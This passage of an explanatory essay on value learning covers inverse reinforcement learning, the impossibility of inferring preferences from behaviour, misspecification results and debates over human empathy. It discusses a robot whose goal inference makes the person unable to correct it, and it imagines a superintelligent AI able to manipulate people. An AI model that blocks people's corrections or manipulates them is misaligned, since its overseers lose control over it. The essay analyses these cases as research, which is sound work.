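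Even information can be intrusive if it is constant. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) propose in *MindHelper* that a robot should step in only when a false belief blocks what the person is doing. If someone is wrong about where an apple is, the robot does nothing until they look for it and cannot find it. In simulated homes, GPT-5.4 intervened in time in only 10.59% of the cases that called for it, and stayed silent in 99.51% of those that did not. The researchers' own system, which keeps a separate record of what each person believes, achieved 35.71% and 99.90% respectively. Both systems err towards leaving people alone, and because they miss most of the cases that call for help, their silence is weak evidence of whether they recognise a mistake.

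The assistant can also prefer help that the person can undo, or that serves every goal they might have. In a maze from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a player asks for "the red door" when there are two. One leads to one gem the player might want and the other leads to two, so the assistant opens the second. In the kitchen, it could put the kettle on, which helps with both tea and coffee.

The remaining safeguard is to let the person correct the inference, but a robot that infers goals can make this impossible even if nobody intends it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) proves this with a small building task. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will add one each. The person wants either shape A, which needs both new blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assigns A a probability of 0.2.

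Suppose the person wants A and puts a block at the side. A person who wanted B would have done the same half the time, so the probability of A rises only from 0.2 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one third. The robot then puts its block on top and completes B. If the person had put theirs on top in protest, the robot would have completed B by putting its own at the side. If the robot's initial probability for A is below one third, no move by the person can stop it from completing B, however rational it assumes they are.

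As a remedy, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B could just as well have started on top, so the robot takes a block at the side as a sign of A and acts on that. This restores the person's control in theory, but the proof covers only people who choose their signals perfectly, and the robot was not tested with anyone. If someone who wanted B put the block at the side by mistake, the robot would confidently build towards the wrong shape. Letting people say "no" or take a block back would be safer than having the robot interpret the same moves more cleverly.

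These replies work well for false beliefs and slips, where people usually welcome the correction as soon as they see it. They work less well for temptation. Alice already knows where the donut store is and what she had planned, so the assistant has nothing to tell her. It has to choose between acting on what she wanted six steps earlier, by steering her past the door, and on what she wants now, by letting her in. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted value as her real preference, but that is a modelling choice, and her walk would look the same if they had chosen otherwise. The assistant can at least offer her Beth's longer route before she sets out and let her decide whether to take it.

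## Why behaviour alone cannot settle the goal

Every inference so far has depended on a model of how the person errs. In the kitchen, the observer assumed that people open the cupboard they intend to nine times in ten. The observer cannot avoid such assumptions by watching for long enough to learn a person's errors and goals together. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proved that behaviour fits every possible goal if nothing limits how the person might err. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) argued that a preference for simple explanations does not help either.

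### Planners and reward functions

The proof divides a person into a reward function R, which gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π:

p(R) = π

The planner p includes everything that can go wrong between wanting something and doing it, such as false beliefs, short horizons, slips and temptation. Any pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function that produces the person's policy is a decomposition of that policy, and the observer has to find the right one.

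Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer has all possible behavioural data. The observer knows the person's whole policy, so it can predict what they would do in every state and would learn nothing from watching further. Because a state can include everything that has happened so far, the policy also covers how the person would react to a correction and what they would answer if asked what they wanted.

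The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that returns π for every reward function. Someone with this planner would do the same things whatever they wanted, so their behaviour is compatible with any R. The planner is almost as unconstrained, since any planner that can produce π from some reward function is also compatible with the behaviour. Behaviour therefore rules out some combinations of planner and reward function, but no reward function on its own.

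That planner is an absurd description of a person, but it is not the only wrong one that fits. Four kinds of pair matter for the rest of the argument:

- The indifferent pair is (p_π, 0), where p_π is the planner from the proof and 0 is a reward function that values everything equally.
- The greedy pair is (p_g, R_π). R_π gives 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else, and p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
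- The anti-greedy pair is (−p_g, −R_π). The person gets −1 for each thing they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- The reversed pair is (−p, −R), where p and R are the person's real planner and reward function. The planner −p treats any reward function as p would treat its opposite, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

The man who stirred salt into his coffee shows what these pairs mean:

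| Reading | What he wants | How he acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| True | Sweet coffee | Does what he expects to sweeten it, believing that the jar holds sugar |
| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | Would stir in the salt whatever he wanted |
| Greedy | To stir in a spoonful from that jar | Does what he most wants at each moment |
| Anti-greedy | Not to stir in a spoonful from that jar | Does what he least wants at each moment |
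| Reversed | Unsweetened coffee | Does what he expects to serve him worst, believing that the jar holds sugar |

The greedy reading takes every action at face value, so it implies that the man has made no mistake. The reversed reading is more dangerous for an assistant to adopt, because it gets his beliefs right but treats his wishes as the opposite of what they are. His disgust at the first sip does not count against this reading either, because a man who always works against his own wishes might also pull a face that misleads anyone trying to help him.

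### What an assistant risks

An assistant that acts on an inferred goal needs to know how much it could lose if the inference is wrong. The usual measure is regret, the difference between the reward that the best policy would earn and the reward that the assistant's policy π does earn:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

V(π, R) is the total reward, as measured by R, that the assistant can expect from following π, and V*(R) is the most that any policy could earn. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who studied agents with corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have:

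max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

The proof compares a reward function R with its reverse, −R. The worst policy for R is the best one for −R, so the largest possible regret under R is V*(R) + V*(−R). Let M be the highest value of this sum, and let R be a reward function that reaches it. If the assistant follows policy π, its regret is V*(R) − V(π, R) when the person wants R, and V*(−R) + V(π, R) when the person wants −R. These two regrets add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

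For example, one person values tea at 1 and coffee at −1, while another has the opposite tastes. An assistant that brings the wrong drink has a regret of 2, the largest possible here. If it cannot tell which person it is serving, the lowest regret it can guarantee is 1, by bringing water, which both value at 0.

Watching the person does not lower this bound, because every reward function remains compatible with what they do. An assistant that settles on one reading and brings tea has therefore given up the safety of water without any guarantee in return. The bound concerns the worst case, though, and says nothing about how often an inferred goal is wrong. To work that out, an observer needs to know how probable each planner is:

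P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

This is the likelihood that inverse planning needs, summed over all planners. The observer cannot calculate it without first choosing P(p). Mindermann and Armstrong compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. They use the term "normative" for such assumptions, which concern a person's goals or rationality and which observation alone cannot establish.

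### The reversed reading in the kitchen

Suppose the observer in the tea example allows for the possibility that the person is contrary, meaning that they tend to do the opposite of what would serve them. The person knows where both drinks are, wants the same drink every day, and has a 0.01 chance of being contrary. As before, the tea is on the right and the coffee is on the left. An ordinary person opens the cupboard with the drink they want nine times in ten, and a contrary person opens the other cupboard just as often. The table shows how likely each combination of drink wanted and ordinary or contrary person is if the person opens the left-hand cupboard day after day.

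| Goal | Planner | Chance of opening the left | Before | After 1 day | After 3 days | After 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.297 | 0.779 | 0.974 | 0.977 |
| Tea | Contrary | 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Tea | Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.202 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| Coffee | Contrary | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The observer quickly rules out an ordinary tea drinker. But every observation is equally likely whether the person is an ordinary coffee drinker or a contrary tea drinker, so the odds between the two stay at their prior value of 0.297 to 0.007, or about 42 to 1, however long the observer watches. If the observer had started with a 0.5 chance that the person was contrary, the probability of coffee would still be 0.3, its starting value, after a thousand days. Asking the person does not help, because a contrary tea drinker would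 also say "coffee".

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) finds the same problem in archives of a person's past messages and reports of their feelings. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same archive but call for different actions. A procedure that relies only on the archive behaves the same way in both, so its chances of being right in each add up to at most one, and in at least one world it will choose wrongly at least half the time. These worlds may differ only in a preference the person has not yet expressed, which a new question could reveal. The reversed pair is a harder case because it gives the same answer as the true pair to every question.

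*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies choices between pairs of options. It explains each choice by how much the person values the two options, how much attention they pay to the difference, and a default, meaning a leaning towards one option for some other reason. Any set of values fits the data if the defaults are

η = ℓ − β(v₁ − v₂)

Here, ℓ is the logarithm of the odds that the person picks option 1, β is their attention, v₁ and v₂ are the values, and η is the default. Someone who picks option 1 about 73% of the time has ℓ ≈ 1. They may value it one unit more than option 2 and have no default. Or they may value it one unit less but have a default of 2 towards it, perhaps because it comes first on the page. More choices of the same kind, or a more powerful model, cannot separate the two explanations. If defaults are ruled out, the person must prefer whichever option they pick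 more often, since attention cannot be negative, but it remains unclear by how much.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

Scientists often have data that fit many theories, and they usually prefer the simplest. A planner that works against its owner seems needlessly complicated, so we might expect a preference for simplicity to rule it out.

Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of an object. A million alternating zeros and ones have a low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a high one, because no program is much shorter than the list itself. If K stands for this complexity, the argument goes as follows:

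1. Any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour contains the policy, since a program only has to apply p to R to get π. This takes one short instruction, so π is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.
2. A program that can print π needs only a few more lines to print the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy pair. All three consist of π and some very simple parts.
3. Each of these pairs is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. For the indifferent pair, K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c for every (p, R) that fits, where c is a small constant.
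4. The reversed pair needs only a minus sign in front of each half of the true pair. Reversing it again gives back the true pair, so neither can be much more complex than the other: |K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c.

The constant can matter. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit of program, so a ten-bit difference would make the shorter pair about 1,000 times as probable as the longer one. However, the true pair is not necessarily the shorter one. In most programming languages, a program that looks for the best action and one that looks for the worst differ by a single comparison sign.

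The argument is only semi-formal because the length of a program depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair takes millions of characters, so the simplest pair would be the true one. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps that build one pair from another add at most c to the length. They prove the inequalities for such languages. Ordinary languages are plausibly reasonable in this sense because the steps are so basic, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

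They also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. One reason is that a true account of the planner would have to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, more strongly for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and can even change in one person after hearing an argument, so behaviour alone does not contain the standard of rationality. Finally, thousands of years of work on human rationality have not produced a simple rule for separating goals from errors.

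None of these reasons proves the conjecture, and a long search that failed is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. But the main conclusion does not depend on the conjecture, because even if the true pair were as simple as any other, it would only tie with the degenerate pairs.

### Unlimited data and an unsolved problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had reached a similar conclusion in a 2015 essay, without proving a theorem. He imagined a deliberately easy version of the problem, in which the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thought even this version was wide open, and that progress in AI would not obviously solve it.

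He argues that if an AI system observes a human expert only to do a task equally well, it can imitate the expert, and a more accurate model of the expert is a better one. To do better than the expert, it must distinguish the behaviour worth keeping from the mistakes it should discard. The model of errors contains this information, so he calls it "the main affair". The usual way to train a model, by rewarding accurate predictions, does not provide it. A perfect prediction of the man with the coffee would include the salt without marking it as a mistake.

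Christiano also doubted that anyone could write the error model by hand. People's departures from rationality are not just random noise, and he expected describing them to be about as hard as describing human behaviour completely. A principled answer to what the human brain optimises might well be reproductive success, which is not what most people mean by their goals.

He made an exception for narrow tasks, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is good enough. Driving may be such a task, unlike designing a city. Almost all the experiments in the earlier sections used narrow tasks, set in mazes, block puzzles and small simulated kitchens. The theorem still applies there, but nobody seriously considers that a player in a small maze with three gems is trying to avoid all of them.

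### When the model is slightly wrong

The observer has to make some assumption, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how accurate it must be. The paper works out which errors the standard models of behaviour can tolerate, given unlimited data.

If an observer assumes that people always act optimally, any error can lead to a wrong inference about the goal. An observer who instead uses the Boltzmann rule will infer a goal with the same best actions as the true one, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every state. The person's errors need not follow the Boltzmann formula. Ranking all policies correctly does require the errors to follow that formula, though the observer can still have the wrong value for α, which sets how reliably the person chooses well.

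The Boltzmann rule is unreliable for short-sighted people because it assumes that a person's most common action is the best one for their goal. In the maze with one key, the short-sighted player's most common action was a mistake.

Errors about how far ahead a person looks, or about how the world works, can do more damage. The reason lies in an ambiguity that remains even when the observer knows the planner exactly. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, behaviour then determines the reward function only up to a "potential", a number Φ attached to each state. The observer can't distinguish R from

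R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is again the discount factor. The person seems to gain γΦ(s′) on reaching each new state and to lose Φ(s) on leaving the old one. Over a whole route these gains and losses cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on where the person started, so R and R′ rank all policies in the same way.

The potential terms stop cancelling if the observer has the discount factor, γ, slightly wrong. If the person's real γ is 0.91 and the observer assumes 0.90, each step leaves a remainder of 0.01 × Φ(s′). Φ can be any size, so a state with a potential of 1,000 leaves a false reward or penalty of 10 for going there, which can outweigh everything the person cares about.

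Skalse and Abate generalised this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all policies identically and 0.5 means that they are almost unrelated. For a wide class of models, including the Boltzmann rule, any error, however small, in γ or in the assumed effects of actions can leave the inferred goal at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one.

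Hong and colleagues, who gave a proportional bound on the expected error, were more optimistic about small mistakes in the model. The disagreement is partly about how to compare reward functions. Hong and colleagues compared them number by number, and Skalse and Abate object that this can treat opposite goals as close. If every reward is tiny, R and −R are nearly the same list of numbers, even though they express opposite preferences.

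The results of Skalse and Abate also describe the worst case. An algorithm need not choose an enormous potential, and Skalse and Abate point out that limiting the possible reward functions could remove the bad cases. For instance, if the observer knew that a person cared about only one particular step, an error in γ would no longer matter. But the true goal must fall within those limits, which is one more assumption the observer has to get right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that nobody can realistically remove all error from a model of human behaviour, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

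### Assumptions that would close the gap

An observer could avoid the simplicity result by choosing a language in which true explanations are short, but only with rough prior knowledge of the planners and goals people have. That is what the observer was trying to find out. When scientists use simplicity to predict events, the choice of language matters less over time, because a theory that is short but wrong soon makes a bad prediction. Here, the competing pairs of planner and goal always make the same predictions, so an initial advantage from the language never disappears.

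Another objection is that the same argument would show that computers have no files. Someone with a complete physical simulation of a computer could predict everything it does without referring to files. Someone could also claim that the disk holds any files at all, by inventing a suitable rule for reading it. Yet nobody concludes that files are unreal or unknowable. People identify them by a rough rule, such as that the files are what appears when the user opens the file viewer. A similar rule for identifying people's values might be that their actions serve those values better than most other things they could have done.

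The comparison is fair, and it shows that the theorem proves only that an observer needs a rule linking goals to behaviour, not that people have no goals. For files, the engineers who designed the system can state the rule. For people, the proposed rule is a weak assumption that hardly anyone would deny. It excludes the reversed and anti-greedy pairs, as well as the indifferent pair, under which no action is better than any other.

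However, the rule does not exclude the greedy pair, under which everything a person does is perfect. It can even exclude the truth if the observer applies it to one action at a time, because salting the coffee served the man's goal worse than leaving the cup alone would have. If the observer applies it to his behaviour as a whole, the rule allows for occasional mistakes but does not identify them. The observer also has to decide what else the man could have done, and whether tasting the contents of the jar first was an option.

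A more practical reply is to learn the planner from tasks whose goals the observer already knows. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in simulation in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. In one of their examples, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who knows that the student wanted to finish on time can learn that the student underestimates how long work takes, and use that when the student's next goal is unclear.

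The method assumes that people plan in the same way in similar tasks, but this is not enough by itself, because a person who always minimises −R also plans in the same way everywhere. Shah and colleagues therefore added one of two assumptions. The first is that the observer knows the reward function in some of the tasks. The observer trains a neural network to imitate how the person turns those rewards into actions, then keeps the network fixed and searches for the rewards that would explain the person's behaviour in the other tasks. The second is that the person is close to optimal, and in this version the observer knows none of the rewards.

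The simulated people moved around a grid and had biases such as short-sightedness, overconfidence or hyperbolic discounting. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong one, but the gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planning method with a neural network, which plans only approximately. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, observers would need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data. That result dates from 2019 and partly reflects the networks of the time. Better networks could reduce the loss, but they would not remove the need for built-in assumptions about human biases.

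Assuming that people are close to optimal excludes the reversed pair, and this is a weak assumption if "close" is defined loosely. But it favours explanations in which people make no mistakes. If applied too strictly, it leads back to the greedy pair and to the conclusion that the graduate student wanted to miss the deadline.

Later work has also relied on knowing some of the goals. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behaviour alone does not determine the goal, and describes several methods that start from known rewards. One method estimates a driver's skill, given that nobody wants to hit an obstacle. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a study of professional tennis players. The researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game, and placed some limits on the form that servers' beliefs could take. This allowed them to infer how each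 server believed different serves would affect the chance of winning.

This is a weak assumption in sport, and it was weaker still in the *Lunar Lander* study by Reddy and colleagues, because the researchers told the players where to land. It becomes much stronger when an observer applies the learned planner to other parts of life. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so someone who judges a serve well may still be bad at estimating how long a paper will take to write.

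We also do not learn from tennis players' serves that they want to win. A contrary player who was trying to lose would serve the same way and give the same interviews afterwards. The researchers dismiss that possibility, as spectators do, because they know what they would want in the player's place.

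## Shared human empathy as the missing assumption

People infer others' goals from their behaviour many times a day, and the others often confirm that the inference is right. If a colleague asks the man who salted his coffee whether he wanted sugar, he will say yes. Anyone who knows his goal can also predict that he will pour the coffee away and try another jar. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour is compatible with every possible goal, so it seems impossible for people to make these inferences.

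In *Is my result wrong*, Stuart Armstrong accepts both this objection and the proof. He thinks people can infer goals from behaviour because they add assumptions that the behaviour does not contain, and because nearly everyone adds the same ones.

### What observers share

Armstrong's explanation relies on two abilities, which he calls modules. The empathy module, E, takes a record of someone's behaviour and returns the goals behind it. The prediction module, P, takes those goals and returns a forecast of what the person will do. Evolution tends to reuse what it has already built, so he expects both modules to differ little from one person to the next. If H and J are two observers, and h_K is the history of K's behaviour in typical circumstances, then

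E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K)

People also apply the module to themselves. K knows things about their own deliberations that no observer can see, and ȟ_K stands for this inner history. Armstrong claims that the answer is still much the same:

E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K) ≈ E_K(ȟ_K)

In the coffee example, H and J are colleagues and K is the man with the cup. Both colleagues conclude that K wanted sugar, and K concludes the same when he thinks about what he was doing. E and P evolved together, so it is unsurprising that forecasts based on E's answers tend to come true.

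If this is right, the agreement between the three of them is weaker evidence than it looks. Two thermometers from the same factory will agree even if the factory marked both scales wrongly. The man's confirmation is not an independent check either, because he interprets himself with the same module.

Armstrong offers this as his interpretation and reports no experiment. The closest thing to a test is research on empathic accuracy, which in effect measures how close E_H(h_K) comes to E_K(ȟ_K), but for passing thoughts rather than the goal of a simple action.

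It is also unclear whether people have a special module for empathy. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* questions the common assumption that empathy is so complex that it must have evolved separately, for its own benefits. Armstrong's argument works equally well if people learn to read one another, as long as they all learn in much the same way. But the origin matters for AI, because if people learn empathy, a machine might be able to learn it too.

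### Predicting people without knowing what they want

An AI system could predict people perfectly and still lack these assumptions. When the person in the kitchen kept opening the left-hand cupboard, the observer became almost certain that they wanted coffee, but only because the observer had initially assumed a 0.01 probability that the person was contrary.

A machine that started by giving this a probability of 0.5 would still give coffee a probability of only 0.3. Both the observer and the machine give a probability of 0.9 to the person opening the left-hand cupboard tomorrow, so tomorrow's choice can't show which of them is right. But the observer would bring coffee and the machine would bring tea. Armstrong attributes the observer's figure of 0.01, which did not come from watching cupboards, to the empathy module.

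Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, develops this into a general claim about what goals are. He starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", a method of prediction in which the observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. This works well for a game-playing program such as AlphaZero, but the "physical stance", which applies the laws of physics, works better for a planet.

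Armstrong's "preference stance" also assigns goals, but it allows for an agent that pursues them badly. It aims to find out what someone wants so that others can help them get it, and the best description for that purpose may differ from the best one for predicting behaviour. He concludes that "this person wants tea" is an interpretation of the person, not a fact about them. It feels like a fact because people make such interpretations by instinct and mostly agree on them.

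People seem to predict each other better when they think in terms of goals and biases, which suggests that people really have them. Armstrong replies that this advantage comes from the observer. "Thor is angry" is a simple explanation of a thunderstorm for people, who know how to imagine an angry man, but for anything without that ability it is far more complicated than electromagnetism. Likewise, people find it easy to see someone as well-meaning but biased, while it might be simpler for a machine without empathy to assume that everyone is fully rational. Armstrong imagines that a superintelligent AI with access to all the world's video feeds, able to predict and manipulate people perfectly, could still conclude that humans never make mistakes, and in his view it would not be wrong.

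### Unusual situations, other cultures and other minds

Armstrong expects the modules to work well only in typical situations. They would start to fail if people altered their own minds at will or merged with machines, or if the modules had to interpret an AI system. He considers the world of *Star Trek* more typical than seventh-century China, because its aliens are mostly exaggerated modern humans, while the Chinese of that time had very different ideas about society, hierarchy and good behaviour. Even so, their minds were close to ours compared with the other minds that could exist.

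People living today also differ in how they explain behaviour. Armstrong cites a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, in which Americans typically pointed to the person's character while Indians gave more weight to the circumstances. An observer who looks to character may therefore take a single misleading action as a sign of a lasting preference, while one who looks to circumstances may be quicker to suspect a mistake.

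These differences can enter an AI system without anyone noticing. In Armstrong's example, programmers build a detector for clickbait, meaning articles that people are likely to click on but would not really want to read. They collect examples, train a neural network and adjust its settings until the results look right. The programmers use their own empathy modules to judge what readers "would really want", so what feels to them like debugging also puts their judgements into the system. Armstrong does not object to this where people largely agree, but he expects such a detector to do badly with readers the programmers would misjudge and with kinds of article that none of them had in mind.

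### Seeing goals that are not there, and missing those that are

Anthropomorphism is the mistake of attributing human motives to things that lack them, such as the wind or the stock market. *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* presents it as a side effect of the empathy module, which lets people recognise a colleague's goal but also leads them to see goals in the weather. If the module were weaker, people would make fewer mistakes of this kind but would misread one another more often.

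Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, replied that the opposite error is dehumanisation, in which someone thinks about a person without empathy. He thinks people partly choose when to empathise. A torturer finds it painful to empathise with the victim and soon learns to stop, while a child enjoys empathising with a teddy bear. In his view, dehumanisation removes the feelings that normally come with thinking about a person but leaves most of the understanding. A prison guard who dehumanises the prisoners can still tell when one is trying to escape.

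In *Dehumanisation errors*, Armstrong agrees only where dehumanisation leads to a wrong interpretation, because by empathy he means insight into another person, not sympathy. He thinks dehumanisation often does lead to one. People tend to see hostile groups as more uniform and better organised than they are, and he says torturers extract less true information than ordinary interrogators. The guard may know that a prisoner wants to get out but not that the prisoner wants to see a sick child, and so misjudge what would make the prisoner stay.

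Armstrong also has to explain how anyone can be wrong about a goal if goals are only interpretations. He defines an error as a departure from how people generally interpret one another and themselves. Because people don't agree perfectly, some cases will have no definite answer. The definition works for the guard, whose view of the prisoner differs from the prisoner's own and from that of most other people. But it can't count a view as mistaken if everyone shares it, including the person concerned, because it provides no other standard.

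### An alien who trusts public speech

Armstrong uses a thought experiment to show how badly an intelligent observer could misjudge humans without the human module. An alien studying humans notices that they say different things in public and in private, and different things when calm and when emotional. Members of her own species are sincere when they speak publicly and with strong emotion, so she assumes the same of humans.

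She finds plenty of support for this. People praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but they also obey them, which fits the praise. She decides that the mockery is a social ritual that helps friends to bond. Some people write calm essays arguing that strong emotions are authentic, and she concludes that even these insincere essays contain a little truth. When people contradict themselves, she attributes it to the complexity of the species and adds details to her theory.

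The obvious way to correct her, sitting down with her and explaining, fails because she gives no weight to private, calm speech. She may even agree politely, since she has learned that humans expect this in such conversations, and it could be a long time before anyone realises she has not changed her mind.

Someone might then try to correct her with a passionate public speech. Other people will be shouting different things, and she has no reason to prefer this speaker. The speech will also sound odd because the speaker planned it calmly in private. She may notice this and add a rule that staged emotion doesn't count as sincere. That rule is true, but it leads her to dismiss the only correction she might have accepted.

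The alien could try to get around this problem by finding cases in which people had a reason to lie, such as when a guest may have broken a vase, and checking whether their public or private statements were true. This would teach her something about human honesty, but she can check independently who broke a vase, which she can't do with what someone wants. To apply the lesson to wishes, she has to assume that people are honest about what they want in the same settings in which they are honest about vases. This is another assumption, although it seems reasonable to a human reader.

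The story also makes her unusually confident. A more careful alien would consider several theories and not act on any of them until she knew more. Humans do not fully agree on the matter either, since some people say what they really think when they are angry and hide it when they are calm. Armstrong leaves open whether such an observer could learn to understand people. A few key assumptions might be enough with plenty of observations, but he suspects that she would need more than we expect.

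### Are preferences facts about people?

The commenter Veedrac rejects the idea that preferences are interpretations. The proof by Mindermann and Armstrong compares mathematical functions, and turning a planner and its reward function into their opposites takes only two minus signs. Veedrac objects that people are physical beings, not arbitrary programs. Nobody has shown that a person who competently pursues good outcomes is physically as simple as one who pursues bad outcomes and reliably fails.

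In the comments on *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Veedrac compares preferences with temperature. A temperature scale can give hotter things larger or smaller numbers, and neither choice is simpler. A machine that tried to maximise the number might therefore cool everything down, but nobody concludes that heat is a matter of interpretation. Likewise, the observer has some freedom in choosing a reward function, but Veedrac thinks the function is meant to measure something factual, so someone who believes that Veedrac would prefer a life of agony to a happy one is factually mistaken.

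Veedrac also uses the example of Thor to argue the opposite. An angry god is a poor explanation of lightning, but it would be the only reasonable one if someone saw Thor in the sky throwing it. People can see that other people have brains, so Veedrac thinks it is also reasonable to assume that they have minds.

Armstrong replies that an outside observer would not necessarily describe humans as having any particular preferences, but this does not trouble him because people can define their preferences, to some extent, through empathy and self-reflection. Ordinary human preferences are the simplest explanation of behaviour for human observers, but not for an AI. He therefore wants AI systems, which can already predict behaviour by other means, to have the human empathy module so that they divide behaviour into goals and mistakes as people do.

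Veedrac then asked about an observer who fully understood conscious experience. Such an observer would know that a person likes one thing more than another, which Veedrac sees as an objective fact about the person's emotional state. If so, an AI that understood minds well enough could discover what people want by itself. Armstrong holds that even complete knowledge of someone's mental algorithm would not reveal their goals without an interpretation, and this remains the main point of dispute.

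Extreme cases favour Veedrac, since it is hard to see what interpretation would make agony something the person wanted. Ordinary cases are less clear. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, points out that wanting and liking depend on separate brain processes, and that researchers can suppress one without affecting the other. If a complete brain scan showed that someone craves coffee but enjoys tea more, an observer would still have to decide whether the craving or the enjoyment counts as the preference.

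### Learning what "want" means from examples

Byrnes thinks people learn the concept of motivation the way they learn any other. A child can learn what a doorknob is without a special module, by hearing the word in ten situations and noticing what they have in common. The child can then recognise new doorknobs, apart from some borderline cases. Byrnes suggests that an alien given ten clear examples of human motivation, and a lot of other information about humans, could form a concept that largely overlaps with ours. One example might be that a person in a normal state of mind who says "I want to do X" is probably motivated to do X.

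Armstrong answered that doorknobs exist in the world, while goals are interpretations that people put on agents. Byrnes replied with the example of a new factory worker whose colleague sometimes says a machine is "flooping" and hits it. The worker gradually learns that flooping usually involves a certain noise, a loose belt and a gear out of place. There may be no precise fact about whether the machine is flooping, but the worker can still learn to use the word. Someone could teach the aliens "wants to take a walk" and "wants to be accepted" in the same way, and after enough examples they would understand "want".

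In Byrnes's view, this does not conflict with the theorem, which is about fitting human behaviour to a model of an agent that pursues a reward function. He thinks humans don't fit that model well. A system that learns from labelled examples does not have to use it.

The two positions are closer than they look, because a label contains more than behaviour. Suppose the machine in the kitchen gives coffee a probability of 0.3, and someone then tells it that the person likes coffee. If the machine assumes that such statements are right 95% of the time, the probability rises to (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05), or about 0.89. If it assumes that the speaker is as likely to be wrong as right, the probability stays at 0.3. The label therefore helps only if the machine already treats it as reliable, and the speaker used human empathy to produce it. Byrnes is right that a machine does not need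 the module to learn the concept, but someone still has to supply the human judgements and tell the machine to accept them.

Byrnes and Armstrong still disagree about how far the concept would extend. Byrnes expects it to match ours as long as the aliens avoid borderline cases. Armstrong expects such methods to generalise badly, because the human judgements behind the examples are reliable only in typical situations. Neither gives experimental evidence. A powerful AI may often face borderline cases, since it could create situations that nobody has labelled.

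### Is there always a goal underneath?

So far, we have assumed that a person has one real goal and that the observer only has to find it. Economists make a similar assumption when they try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned without mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach, "preference purification", treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. They see no psychological evidence for such an agent.

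In one example, experimenters gave some students a coffee mug and asked what price they would sell it for. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various amounts of money. In both cases a student went home with either a mug or some cash, but the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. It is hard to think of a good reason for such a large difference, but that does not tell us whether the sellers valued the mug too highly or the choosers valued it too little.

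In another experiment, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy one in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, even if the delivery time was the same. An observer could treat the afternoon choice as a mistake caused by hunger, but could also argue that people who have just had lunch forget how much they enjoy a chocolate bar.

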